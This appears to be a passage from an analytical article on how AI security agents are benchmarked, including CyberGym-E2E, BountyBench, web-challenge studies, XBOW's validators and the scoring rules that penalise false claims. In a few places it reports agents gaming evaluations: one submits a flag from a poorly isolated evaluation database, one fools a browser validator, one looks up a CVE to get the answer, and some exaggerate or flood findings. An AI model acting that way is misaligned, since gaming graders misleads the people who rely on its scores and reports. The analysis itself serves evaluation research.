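Shi and colleagues, a group that overlaps with CyberGym's, designed CyberGym-E2E to give credit for unlisted flaws. It covers 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects. An agent gets only the code and the tools to build it, and has to find a vulnerability, prove it with a crash and write a patch. The run succeeds if the patch stops that crash and the program still passes its functional tests, whichever vulnerability the agent found. Afterwards, the graders check whether the patch also stops the known proof for the listed vulnerability. (This benchmark also keeps the promise, since the first instruction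 is to "find the vulnerability in the source code".)

| Model | Fixed any vulnerability | Fixed the listed one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending cap | 62.6% | 26.2% |

How the models compare depends heavily on the column. Two thirds of GPT-5.4's successes involved a flaw other than the listed one. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is 22 points in the first column and less than 2 in the second. Opus 4.6 without a spending cap is behind GPT-5.4 in one column and ahead in the other.

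When each run produces a single finding, the best solution is to publish both figures, as Shi and colleagues do, because neither column is correct in general. Counting only the listed vulnerability penalizes an agent for finding other real flaws. But if any crash counts, the agent is rewarded for picking the easiest flaw in an old program, which may contain dozens that developers have since fixed.

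When an agent can make many claims, the grader should check each unlisted claim before calling it false. Suppose a program has 8 listed vulnerabilities and an agent makes 10 claims, of which four match the list, three are real but unlisted, and three fail the check. Precision is 40% if only listed vulnerabilities count, and 70% if the confirmed discoveries count too. Recall is 4 of 8 in either case. Adding the three discoveries to the list would raise this agent's recall to 7 of 11, but the grader would then have to rescore every other agent against the longer list. Even then, the comparison wouldn't be quite fair, because the added vulnerabilities are all ones this agent found.

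### Newer models and larger budgets

CyberGym's published scores are now mostly of historical interest. The best result on the full benchmark was 17.9%, for Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a 300-task sample with a large reasoning budget. The developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have since included CyberGym in their system cards.

These newer scores are hard to compare with each other or with the old ones. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a technical report on a family of security models, compares models on all 1,507 tasks, but uses the developers' own figures for closed models and a common setup for the open ones. That setup does not limit the number of turns, whereas Wang and colleagues stopped their agents after 100 steps.

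CyberGym-E2E provides a better-controlled comparison. With a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task, GPT-5.2-Codex found and fixed some vulnerability in 20.7% of an initial 615 tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 65.9% of the full 920. Removing the spending cap raised Opus 4.6's rate from 37.9% to 62.6%, so the budget can matter about as much as a new generation of models. The budget matters more in a search than in most tests because an agent that runs out of money after reading a tenth of the code gets the same score as one that read all of it and misjudged it.

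### How BountyBench grades a search for an unnamed flaw

A crash is a poor test for many vulnerabilities in web software, because an attack can succeed without crashing anything. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author also led Cybench, grades open searches another way. It includes 25 open-source systems, set up with their servers and databases, and 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid outside researchers bug bounties of $10 to $30,485.

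Each vulnerability has three tasks. In Patch, the agent receives details of the vulnerability and has to fix it. In Exploit, it receives the original report and has to carry out a specified attack. In Detect, the agent receives only the code, access to the running system and any logins it needs, and has to find a vulnerability and write a script that exploits it.

One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers. A logged-in user of Lunary could delete another organisation's project because the code never checked who owned it. A successful script for the Detect task logs in as one user, tries to delete another user's project and reports whether the project is gone. The evaluator runs the script on the current version of Lunary, then on copies that each have one known vulnerability fixed. If the script succeeds on the current version and fails on at least one copy, it must depend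 on the flaw fixed there, so the evaluator can tell which vulnerability the agent found without having named it in advance. The agent also gets credit if its script visibly damages the system, for example by making the server unavailable.

Like CyberGym's rule, this method gives no credit to an agent that finds a real vulnerability that isn't among the known ones. The agent's script will normally succeed on every copy, just as a worthless script that always reports success would.

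The method also relies on the script to report its own success. On a system with one known vulnerability, a script that ignored the system and reported success or failure with equal probability would report success on the current version and failure on the fixed copy a quarter of the time. Running each script five times on both versions and requiring consistent results would cut that to about one in a thousand. There is no sign that any agent submitted such a script, and the researchers reviewed the runs by hand. But an unreliable exploit could also pass or fail by luck.

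The Detect task's wording comes closer than CyberGym's to leaving open whether a vulnerability exists. The agent's task is to "assess whether the codebase has a vulnerability" and to exploit it "if so". But the same prompt begins by telling the agent to make sure it identifies a serious vulnerability with a high payout, and later explains what to do "after you identify the vulnerability". There is no format for reporting that the code is sound, and wrong submissions carry no penalty. Since all 40 tasks contain a vulnerability, taking the word "whether" seriously could only lower an agent's score.

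### What the hints were worth

Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents with models from early 2025, giving each agent up to three attempts at every task. Three were Claude Code and two versions of Codex. The other five used a simpler framework based on the Cybench agent.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
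| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Simple agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Simple agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Simple agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Simple agent, GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Simple agent, o3-high | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

The best Detect result is 5 vulnerabilities out of 40, and most other results are one or two. Refusals lowered some scores because they count as failed searches. Codex with o3-high declined to continue in 14.1% of its runs.

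Knowing the vulnerability made a much larger difference in BountyBench than in CyberGym. The simple agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 5.0% on Detect and 67.5% on Exploit, probably because many of BountyBench's attacks are easy once described. For example, deleting another user's project takes a few ordinary requests to the server, while a proof in CyberGym may be a malformed file of several thousand bytes.

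However, in addition to information, an agent in the Exploit task receives the script that will check its attack, and can run it before submitting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tested its exploit first in 20 of its 27 successful runs. Part of the gap between Detect and Exploit therefore comes from access to this check.

The researchers added two steps between these tasks. The first gave agents the vulnerability's type in the Common Weakness Enumeration. The second added the title of the bounty report, which can give away nearly everything. For example, the title for Lunary mentions a bug "to delete any org project". Agents performed better with more information, and every agent scored significantly above zero when given the title.

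With no hint, the eight agents found vulnerabilities worth $9,700 in bounties. When told only the type of vulnerability, they found $18,705 worth. These sums count a vulnerability once for each agent that found it, so they grow with the number of agents. (In an earlier summary covering five agents, Zhang and colleagues gave the total without hints as $5,855.) If each bounty counts only once, the hint raised the total by about half, from $5,825 to $8,830. But Codex with o4-mini and the simple agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro both earned less with the hint than without it, which suggests that luck played a large part in results this small.

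Zhang and colleagues suggest that a bounty hunter could get the benefit of this hint without knowing the weakness type, by having an agent search for each of the fewer than 1,000 types in turn. The experiment doesn't support this as well as it seems to, because every agent received the correct type. An agent working through the list would nearly always be looking for a flaw that isn't there, and BountyBench doesn't measure how often an agent then reports one anyway. Cost is also a problem, since running all eight agents with the correct type cost $1,048. At the same rate, trying each of the 27 types that occur in the benchmark would have cost about $28,000, more than the $18,705 in bounties.

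A better version of the experiment would also give some agents the wrong vulnerability type, or the right type on a patched target, and count the false claims.

### Using patched targets to check the test

Patched targets can also reveal faults in the test itself. If the evaluator closes the only known way into a system and an agent still records a success, the agent may have found an unknown vulnerability or a gap in the patch. It may also have obtained the answer from somewhere it shouldn't have, or the grader may accept failed attempts. Leaks and grading faults are hard to notice on vulnerable targets, because a success there looks normal.

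The rate of such successes also roughly limits how far the main score can be trusted. If an agent succeeds on 30% of the vulnerable targets and 5% of the patched ones, about 5 of those 30 points may have nothing to do with the known vulnerabilities. Someone has to read the runs to find out what caused those successes.

CyberGym's incomplete patches are a documented case of a grading fault found in this way. One was in GDAL, a library for geographic data that could crash on damaged images. The maintainers needed three separate changes to fix the flaw, but the benchmark's patched version contained only the first. That version passed the automatic checks because the known proof no longer crashed it. The agents then wrote different proofs, which crashed it in the same place as before. They had reproduced the right vulnerability, but the rule counted this as a failure. After finding the 18 cases,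 Wang and colleagues replaced each patched version with the first one that completely fixed the flaw.

Zhang and colleagues run a similar check before testing any agent. They write their own exploit for each vulnerability and confirm that it works on the original system and fails on the patched one. This would catch a faulty scoring check that accepted every attempt.

A patched target would not catch every leak, though. In one Detect run, the title given as a hint contained the vulnerability's CVE number. Claude Code looked up the number on the curl project's website, read how the flaw worked and exploited it. An exploit written with that help would fail on the patched version, just like one from an agent that had found the flaw by reading the code. An evaluator has to block web access to prevent this kind of leak, or read the logs to catch it.

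## Live web applications with broad scope, open lists of findings and automatic validators

BountyBench points an agent at one system, whereas professionals who test a company's web applications must choose among many sites and report any flaws they find. Some evaluations reproduce parts of this work by having agents attack running sites, often without the source code. These evaluations differ mainly in what counts as a finding: a flag, a report that an expert confirms, a match with a list of known flaws, or evidence that a program can check.

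### Ten sites, one at a time or all at once

Wiz, a cloud security company, and Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, built ten websites, each with a vulnerability modelled on a real incident. Their *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* compares two ways of having agents attack the sites. In the directed tasks, an agent got the address of one site and had to find the vulnerability and use it to retrieve a flag. In the broad task, the agent got the domain that hosted all ten sites and had to decide where to look. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025 and now well behind the best models.

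| | One site at a time | Whole domain |
|---|---|---|
| Sites solved | 9 of 10, the same nine for each model | Fewer than nine, though a run often found several flags |
| Cost per flag | Under $1 for six sites, $1 to $10 for three | 2 to 2.5 times as much |
| Proof of success | Flag | Flag |

The study does not report the number of runs in either condition or the exact number of sites solved in the broad condition, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the difference. On three of the nine sites, agents succeeded in only 30% to 60% of directed runs. Wiz Research and Irregular still counted these sites as solved because a run costs about $2 and a few more would probably produce the flag. At a 30% success rate, five runs have an 83% chance of producing at least one success.

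This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of search, because the sites and flags stayed the same. But the broad task changed more than the starting point, since one run had to cover ten sites and may have had less time for each. The cost ratio also leaves out the flags that agents never found. Still, the study's explanation is plausible: agents jumped between subdomains, tried superficial checks and seldom followed a promising lead for long, while a human tester narrowed the search once something looked interesting.

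The agents sometimes struggled with search in the directed tasks too. On one site, a folder of uploaded files was open to the internet. The agents guessed folder names from lists they had written themselves, and failed when the right name wasn't on the list. The tenth site's passwords were in the public history of its code. No agent solved it, because none looked outside the site.

In the broad task, the models weren't told where the flaws were, but they were told that flaws existed. SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges* reports that the models had to find all ten flags. If so, they also knew how many to expect. Wiz Research and Irregular kept the flags partly because agents without a clear sign of success tended to report false positives and exaggerate minor findings. They give no figures for this, so the comparison doesn't measure the agents' judgment. Wiz has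 since built a suite of 257 challenges, which also avoids using a language model as judge and generates new flags for each session.

Flags can mislead evaluators as well. One agent ran out of ideas for attacking its target, found a poorly isolated database that belonged to the evaluation itself, and submitted the flag stored there.

Wiz Research and Irregular also describe a real incident in which a hint seems to have misled an agent. A customer's server had behaved suspiciously, and the agent received a list of three directories that an initial scan had found on it. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour but made no progress. A human investigator then searched a much longer list of possible addresses and, within about five minutes, found an administration page that still accepted its default password. This is only one case, and the human had the advantage of watching the agent fail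 first. Still, it illustrates the risk of misleading hints, which BountyBench did not test.

### A university network with no answer key

Without flags, someone has to read the reports. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Nobody had planted flaws in the network or knew how many it had. The researchers checked the submissions with the university's IT staff.

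The table includes the five agent setups that submitted anything. Two use ARTEMIS, the researchers' own framework, in which a supervising model directs others and a separate module checks findings before submission.

| | Submissions | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 (97%) | 25 to 111 each |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 (82%) | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) | 53.2 |
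| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 (80%) | 19.4 |

The better ARTEMIS setup came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The score rewards severe and technically difficult findings, and its formula has no deduction for invalid ones. A tester who exploited a flaw got points for how hard it was to detect plus points for how hard it was to exploit. A tester who only confirmed that the conditions for the flaw were present got the detection points minus a fifth of the exploitation points. Oddly, this means that if two flaws were equally hard to detect, confirming the one that was harder to exploit earned fewer points.

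The professionals' 69 valid reports covered 49 different vulnerabilities. Most people found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. There were probably many more that nobody found, so recall is unknown.

The agents also had to decide when to stop. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the professionals had at least ten hours and kept submitting findings throughout. The ARTEMIS setups worked for the full ten hours that counted. On Cybench, GPT-5 had scored about the same in ARTEMIS (48.6%) and CyAgent (45.9%), but on the university network its score in ARTEMIS was almost three times its score in CyAgent. These are single runs, but they suggest that the network tested planning and persistence in a way that Cybench did not.

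### Matching reports to a list that can grow

Having experts read every report is slow and makes a test hard to repeat. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, proposed a protocol in May 2026 that automates most of this work but can still give credit for unexpected findings:

1. Experts list the target's known vulnerabilities and describe each one.
2. A language model compares each report with every entry on the list and marks all the entries that might describe the same vulnerability, whatever the wording.
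3. An algorithm pairs reports with entries so that there are as many pairs as possible, with no report or entry in more than one pair.
4. From time to time, experts read new kinds of reports that matched nothing. If they confirm a vulnerability, they add it to the list and rescore the agents automatically.

Each paired report is a true claim. A report that matches an entry but is left unpaired is a duplicate, which gets no credit but does not count as a false claim. A report that matches no entry is a false claim unless an expert later confirms it.

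Suppose an online shop has three known flaws. Customers can read each other's invoices (A), customers can change each other's addresses (B), and the search page runs scripts hidden in a link (C). An agent submits five reports:

| Report | Possible matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customers can get at other customers' data | A, B | Paired with B |
| 2. Invoice pages don't check who is asking | A | Paired with A |
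| 3. Any customer can download any invoice | A | Duplicate |
| 4. The login page reveals who has an account | None | False claim |
| 5. The product filter allows SQL injection | None | False claim |

The agent made two true claims, two false claims and one duplicate, so its precision is 50% and its recall is 67%. If the grader had matched report 1 to the first entry it fitted, A, reports 2 and 3 would both have become duplicates and recall would have been 33%. Suppose an expert now confirms that report 4 describes a real vulnerability. The list grows to four entries, of which the agent has found three, and only one claim is still false, so precision and recall both become 75%.

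A weakness of the protocol is that it always gives the agent the benefit of the doubt when a report is vague, because it makes as many pairs as possible. In the example, report 1 is too vague to show whether the agent had noticed flaw B, but it gets credit for B because report 2 can only be paired with A.

Conde and colleagues tested the matching on 50 reports that experts had already judged, 25 true and 25 false. The model they chose, GPT-5.4 Mini, got about one wrong per run. But each true report matched a different entry, so this was a weak test of how the protocol handles repeated reports.

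They then tried the protocol on Claude Code and two open-source hacking agents, Strix and PentAGI. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other two each ran with four models. All nine setups attacked each of three deliberately vulnerable web applications three times, starting with only a web address. Experts had listed 108 vulnerabilities in the applications, including 20 in one that was originally a CTF challenge with a single flag.

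The table shows the four setups with the highest F1. Conde and colleagues report Claude Code's precision and the differences between setups, and the other precision figures are calculated from these. The recall figures are estimates that fit the published differences in F1.

| Setup | Precision | Recall, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 45% |
| PentAGI, Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 43% |
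| PentAGI, GPT-5.4 | 82% | 30% |
| Strix, Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 26% |

Even the best setup missed about half of the known vulnerabilities in a single run. Strix made very few false claims but found little more than half as many vulnerabilities as Claude Code running the same model. This difference comes from the software around the model, and a test with one flag per target could easily have missed it.

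When the reports from three runs were merged, Strix with Sonnet nearly doubled its recall and remained fairly precise. This gave it the best merged F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. PentAGI with Sonnet also gained recall, but it accumulated so many false claims that its F0.5 fell below its single-run average. Merging can lower precision because a true finding counts only once even if several runs report it, while every new false claim adds to the total.

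False claims also accumulated towards the end of two of Claude Code's three runs on one application, and in one of these the true findings were already levelling off. The agent would have produced a better report by stopping earlier, but its instructions were to "find and exploit all vulnerabilities".

Those instructions promise that there is something to find, and every target had at least one vulnerability. Vulnerabilities were also far more common in the targets than in ordinary software, where precision would probably be lower than 81%.

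### Evidence that a program can check

XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, does not use a language model for the final check. In his 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt explained that the agent has to provide evidence for each claim, and that an ordinary program, called a validator, tests it.

The simplest evidence is a secret that an outsider should not be able to read. Before the attack, XBOW plants a random string somewhere protected, such as in a file on the server, a database or another user's private profile. If the agent returns the string, it must have got past some protection. The string serves as an oracle, like the flag in a CTF, but nobody has promised that there is a way to reach it.

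For other flaws, the validator repeats the attack. If an agent claims it can make a page run a script, the validator opens the page in an automated browser and checks that the script runs on the right site. This method requires no cooperation from the site's owner, but it is easier to fool. In one case, an agent supplied an address that made the browser run the script without involving the target, and the validator accepted it until XBOW fixed the check.

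XBOW used validators to search web applications packaged on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software. It attacked each chosen package 100 times for each of up to four types of flaw. With so many attempts, even a validator that is rarely wrong can produce false findings. If it wrongly accepted one attempt in 1,000, then 400 attempts on a package with no flaws would have a 33% chance of producing at least one false finding. If a validator instead requires the attacker to produce a long random string, the chance of passing by guessing is practically zero.

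By XBOW's count, the search led to 174 reported vulnerabilities, and about 650 more issues had yet to be reported. At the time of the talk, 22 of the reports had received CVE numbers and most of the rest were pending. The talk gives no number for rejected claims, so these figures don't show how many the validators filtered out.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives a fuller breakdown for HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports there after its staff reviewed them. Of the 886 with a decision, the companies had accepted 433 (49%) and marked 208 (23%) as duplicates of earlier reports. They had marked the other 245 (28%) "informative" or "not applicable". Many of the informative reports concerned flaws that a company's rules excluded, so they were not necessarily wrong. Still, these numbers are inconsistent with XBOW's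 statement on the same page that the companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* cites critics who thought most of XBOW's successes were minor bugs.

An outside check was more favourable. In spring 2026, Carettoni and Trummer's *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms* tested XBOW and a competitor, Aikido, on two randomly chosen open-source web applications. Their company, Doyensec, checked every finding by hand. Aikido paid for the study but did not take part in collecting the results.

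| | Fider, a feedback site | Photoview, a photo gallery |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW | 24 of 25 findings real | 7 of 7 |
| Aikido | 17 of 19 | 32 of 32 |

Both products were right roughly 96% or 97% of the time, far more often than the older general-purpose agents in the DZone test. They were less good at judging severity. The reviewers changed the severity rating of about a third of the real findings, nearly always lowering it.

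Carettoni and Trummer chose not to measure missed vulnerabilities because nobody knows how many these applications contain. Their results still put an upper limit on the share found. If Aikido's 32 findings in Photoview were all separate flaws, XBOW found at most 7 of 32, or 22%. The reviewers thought eight of the 32 had no real impact, but leaving those out only raises the limit to 29%. XBOW could use only one account at the time, so it may have missed flaws that let one user reach another's data.

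### Real flaws that fail the check

A strict validator can reject a real flaw because the agent cannot produce the required evidence. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of a flaw that lets outsiders read files on a server. A lenient validator accepts a request that returns one standard system file. This can produce false positives, and in one of his examples an agent had accidentally read that file from its own machine. A stricter validator requires a script that can fetch any file by name. This is much harder to satisfy by accident, but it also rules out a real flaw that exposes only some files.

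Other flaws don't fit any available check. A planted secret reveals only flaws that let someone read what they shouldn't. It would miss the BountyBench flaw that let a Lunary user delete another organisation's project, because the deletion exposes no secret. *Antiproof* (2026) notes that sanitizers also detect only some kinds of flaw.

The Lunary flaw is an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), in which a user can access something that belongs to someone else by changing an identifier in a request. Reported IDORs need checking. According to *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?*, by the security vendor Semgrep, 78% of the IDOR findings that Claude made in Semgrep's first study were false positives. But a program cannot easily check them, because a response that shows one user's data to another may be correct on a photo-sharing site and a serious leak at a bank.

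Muñoz (2026), in *Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”*, explains how XBOW checks reported IDORs. Its agents first log in under different roles and record what each role can normally do. When another agent reports a possible IDOR, a validator that uses a language model argues for and against the claim based on those records. XBOW has therefore gone back to relying on a model's judgment for IDORs, though with better information. Muñoz reports fewer false positives but gives no numbers.

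Requiring evidence for each finding can discard real flaws, and *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) gives a rough idea of how many. Participants tried to reproduce 150 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities from the published instructions. They reproduced 42 (28%) directly and another 76 after repairing the code or filling in missing details, but never reproduced the remaining 32 (21%). If an agent had reported all 150 with the published instructions as its only evidence, a validator that merely followed those instructions would have accepted 42, giving a precision of 100% and a recall of 28%.

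An agent can often do better than this, because it can test and repair its evidence before submitting it. But some web flaws depend on earlier steps in the application, such as a customer placing an order. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out that nobody can confirm these flaws by running a proof once. The validator has to recreate the earlier steps first.

Requiring an exploit also affects what a benchmark measures. XBOW tests new models on old versions of web applications with known vulnerabilities, and a model passes only if it produces a validated exploit within 80 actions. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer of these vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6. Losing access to the running site hurt the results more than losing the source code, even though the code alone was enough to find every vulnerability in the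 set. XBOW, which sells tests of running sites, sees this as evidence that such tests are valuable. But a model without a running site cannot test its exploit, so it may fail the benchmark even when it has correctly identified the flaw.

Ziegler found a similar problem when Mythos Preview itself judged claims. It rejected false positives better than many earlier models, but it sometimes also rejected real vulnerabilities because the evidence did not formally meet its criteria.

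Evaluators can reduce the damage by recording more than acceptance and rejection. *P2Patch* (2026), which describes a system for repairing vulnerabilities, gives each proof one of three outcomes: reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. The result is inconclusive if the software fails to build or the test runs out of time, because neither shows that the attack no longer works. If evaluators had applied the same rule to claims, they would have recorded the 108 vulnerabilities that participants could not reproduce directly as inconclusive instead of false.

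## How scoring rules price a false claim

Whether an agent should report a flaw it suspects but can't confirm depends on how likely it is to be right and how large the penalty is for a false claim. Every scoring rule sets that penalty, even if its designers never thought about it.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a right claim earns 1 point, a wrong claim loses c points, and silence earns nothing. A claim with probability q of being right then earns an average of

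q − (1 − q)c

points. This is positive, so the claim is worth making, whenever

q > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 0.5, a solver should report anything with more than a one-in-three chance of being real. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Without a penalty the threshold is zero, so the solver should report even faint suspicions.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts from the threshold instead. It proposes that evaluators choose a confidence target t and state it in the test's instructions: "Answer only if you are > t confident". The instructions would add that a mistake costs t / (1 − t) points and that "I don't know" scores zero. This is the break-even rule solved for c. A target of 75% needs a penalty of 3. (The paper's list of examples has 2, evidently a slip. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models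 for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version, use 3.)

Most popular tests of language models give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. For factual questions, Kalai and colleagues propose that these tests penalize wrong answers, because developers give less attention to separate hallucination tests.

They also describe an equivalent rule without deductions, in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention t. This works for a quiz, which has a fixed number of questions, but not for an audit. An auditor could make any number of claims, so nobody can award partial credit for each one the auditor decided not to make.

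### Three agents under four rules

Suppose an evaluator gives three agents the same two targets. Target A has three bugs and target B has none, but the agents don't know this. The silent agent claims nothing. The careful agent makes two true claims and one false claim on A, and no claims on B. The flooding agent reports all three bugs in A, but also makes 27 false claims on A and 30 on B.

| Scoring rule | Silent | Careful | Flooding | Effect of the 30 false claims on B |
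|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall alone | 0% | 67% | 100% | None |
| F1 over both targets | 0 | 0.67 | 0.10 | Lowers F1 from 0.18 to 0.10 |
| +1 / −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −25.5 | Costs 15 points |
| Accuracy multiplier for each target | 0 | 1.98 | 1.03 | None |

(The last row applies the multiplier from DARPA's final to one point per true claim.)

Scoring by recall alone ranks the flooding agent first, and its 57 false claims do not lower its score. EVMbench, a smart-contract benchmark that OpenAI, Paradigm and OtterSec released in February 2026, scores its detection task this way. An agent audits a code repository and writes a report, and a language model checks how many of the 120 known vulnerabilities the report contains. The best agent found 45.6%. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested 26 combinations of model, software and settings on the same tasks, and the best found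 47.5%. Both figures could come from short, accurate reports or from very long ones. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not penalise false positives either, and suggest that agents are therefore further from replacing human auditors than the scores imply.

F1 ranks the careful agent first, but it also ranks the flooding agent above the silent one. F1 is twice the number of true claims, divided by the number of claims plus the number of known bugs, so one more claim raises F1, on average, if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. That threshold is 33% for the careful agent, the same as with a penalty of 0.5, but only 4.8% for the flooding agent. An agent with a lower F1 has a lower threshold, and the threshold is never more than 50%.

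F1 can also fail to penalize false claims on target B, depending on how the evaluator calculates it. If the evaluator computes F1 separately for each target, an agent that correctly reports nothing on B gets zero divided by zero. The 30 false claims on B make no difference if the evaluator drops B or counts that result as 0. If the evaluator counts it as 1, the careful agent averages 0.83, the silent one 0.50 and the flooding one 0.09, so the silent agent moves from last place to second.

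The careful agent also scores higher under the multiplier, but false claims on B don't lower the flooding agent's score because it has no points there to lose. A milder flooding agent, with three true claims and nine false ones on A, would score 2.05, slightly more than the careful agent, no matter how many false claims it made on B. Calculating accuracy over both targets together would lower the original flooding agent's score from 1.03 to 0.56.

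The flooding agent scores below the silent one only under the fixed penalty. That rule subtracts the same amount, c, for a false claim on either target, regardless of the agent's other claims. But the ranking depends on c. The flooding agent would beat the silent one if c were below 1/19, and would also beat the careful one if c were below 1/56.

### The OWASP Benchmark score

Testers of automatic code scanners have long used a score that counts both missed flaws and false alarms. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, maintains a benchmark of 2,740 small Java programs, each of which either contains a particular flaw or only appears to. A scanner's score is its recall minus its false positive rate, the same net score used earlier for paired functions.

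Under this score, the penalty for a false claim, relative to the reward for a true one, depends on how many items are vulnerable. With V vulnerable items and S safe ones, a true claim adds 1/V and a false claim subtracts 1/S, so c equals V/S. A claim breaks even when the item's chance of being vulnerable is V / (V + S), which is the prevalence of vulnerable items in the test. A solver gains, on average, by reporting any item with a higher chance than that.

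At a prevalence of 50%, this means a penalty of 1. But if only 10 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, the penalty for a false claim is about a hundredth of the reward for a true one. The example model from the first section, with 9 true claims and 99 false ones, would get a net score of 0.80. With a fixed penalty of 0.5 per false claim, it would score −40.5 points.

A more basic problem arises when the target is a whole program, because calculating the false positive rate requires a count of safe items. The OWASP Benchmark has such a count because each of its small programs is one item. In an open code base, an item could be a line, a function, a file or a way of reaching a function, and the choice can change the rate. Suppose targets A and B together have 1,000 functions in 100 files, each bug is in a different file, and every false claim points to a different safe file.

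| Unit | Careful agent | Flooding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Files | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Whole targets | 1.00 | 0 |

Scoring by function puts the flooding agent well ahead, because its 57 false claims are few compared with the 997 safe functions, but scoring by file puts it behind. Scoring by whole target gives it no credit, because it reported both the vulnerable target and the clean one. Scoring by target is easy to apply, but it needs many clean targets and ignores how many false claims an agent made on each.

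### Counting false claims per target

Radiologists have a similar problem, because a scan may show several lesions or none, and a radiologist may mark any number of suspicious spots. Ordinary receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis plots recall against the false positive rate as the radiologist's threshold changes. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* explains that this works only if the radiologist makes a single yes-or-no decision per case.

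Free-response ROC analysis replaces the false positive rate with the average number of false marks per case, so nobody has to count the healthy spots. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, which used the method on CT scans, notes that the vertical axis (the share of lesions found) stops at 1, while the horizontal axis (false marks per case) has no upper limit.

On such a plot, the careful agent has 67% recall at 0.5 false claims per target, and the flooding agent has 100% recall at 28.5. Counting false claims per thousand lines of code instead would rescale the horizontal axis equally for every agent tested on the same targets, so unlike the choice of unit in the OWASP score, it couldn't change which agent does better.

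To draw a whole curve, the evaluator needs a confidence rating for each claim. These ratings can make a flooding agent look much better. Suppose it had ranked its 60 claims by confidence, and the three real bugs came first, second and fifth. A developer who read only the top two claims would find as many bugs as the careful agent did, with no false claims. A developer who read the top five would find all three bugs, with one false claim per target. The same 60 claims in random order would be nearly useless, but recall and precision over the whole list would be the same for both orderings.

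Two refinements from radiology would also help in security. Patients with many lesions count for more in the basic method, so the lung nodule study uses a variant that gives each patient the same total weight. A benchmark has the same problem when a few programs contain many of its known vulnerabilities, as PDFBox and POI did in DARPA's final. Another variant uses only the most confident false mark on each case, so one very bad case cannot dominate the average. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* took false marks only from normal cases, as recommended, in one of its two analyses. The other analysis had too few normal cases to do this, as would a security benchmark with hardly any clean targets.

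The vertical axis still requires a list of known bugs, which an audit of current software lacks.

### Choosing the penalty

A curve shows the available trade-offs between false positives and misses but doesn't determine which one is best. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a review, notes that too many false positives can overload analysts and too many misses can make a detector unsafe to rely on.

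As an invented example, suppose a maintainer needs two hours to check any claim, and learning of a real bug saves 40 hours of later work. A claim is worth checking if it has more than a 5% chance (2/40) of being right. A true claim saves a net 38 hours and a false one wastes 2, so the penalty c is 2/38, or about 0.05. This is far below the penalties of 1 to 9 that Kalai and colleagues use.

At these values, checking the flooding agent's 60 claims takes 120 hours and saves 120 hours, which is no better than reporting nothing. The careful agent gains 74 hours. But if finding each bug would save more than 114 hours, which seems plausible for a serious flaw in widely used software, the flooding agent gains more than the careful agent because it found the third bug.

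This calculation assumes the maintainer has time to check everything. With only 20 hours, they can check ten claims. Ten random claims from the flooding agent would contain half a real bug on average, while the careful agent's three claims take six hours to check and contain two real bugs. The careful agent is then the better choice however much harm a bug does. A fixed penalty doesn't capture this effect, because it deducts the same amount for the sixtieth false report as for the first. Also, a maintainer who gives up after the twentieth false report will never see the real bugs further down the list.

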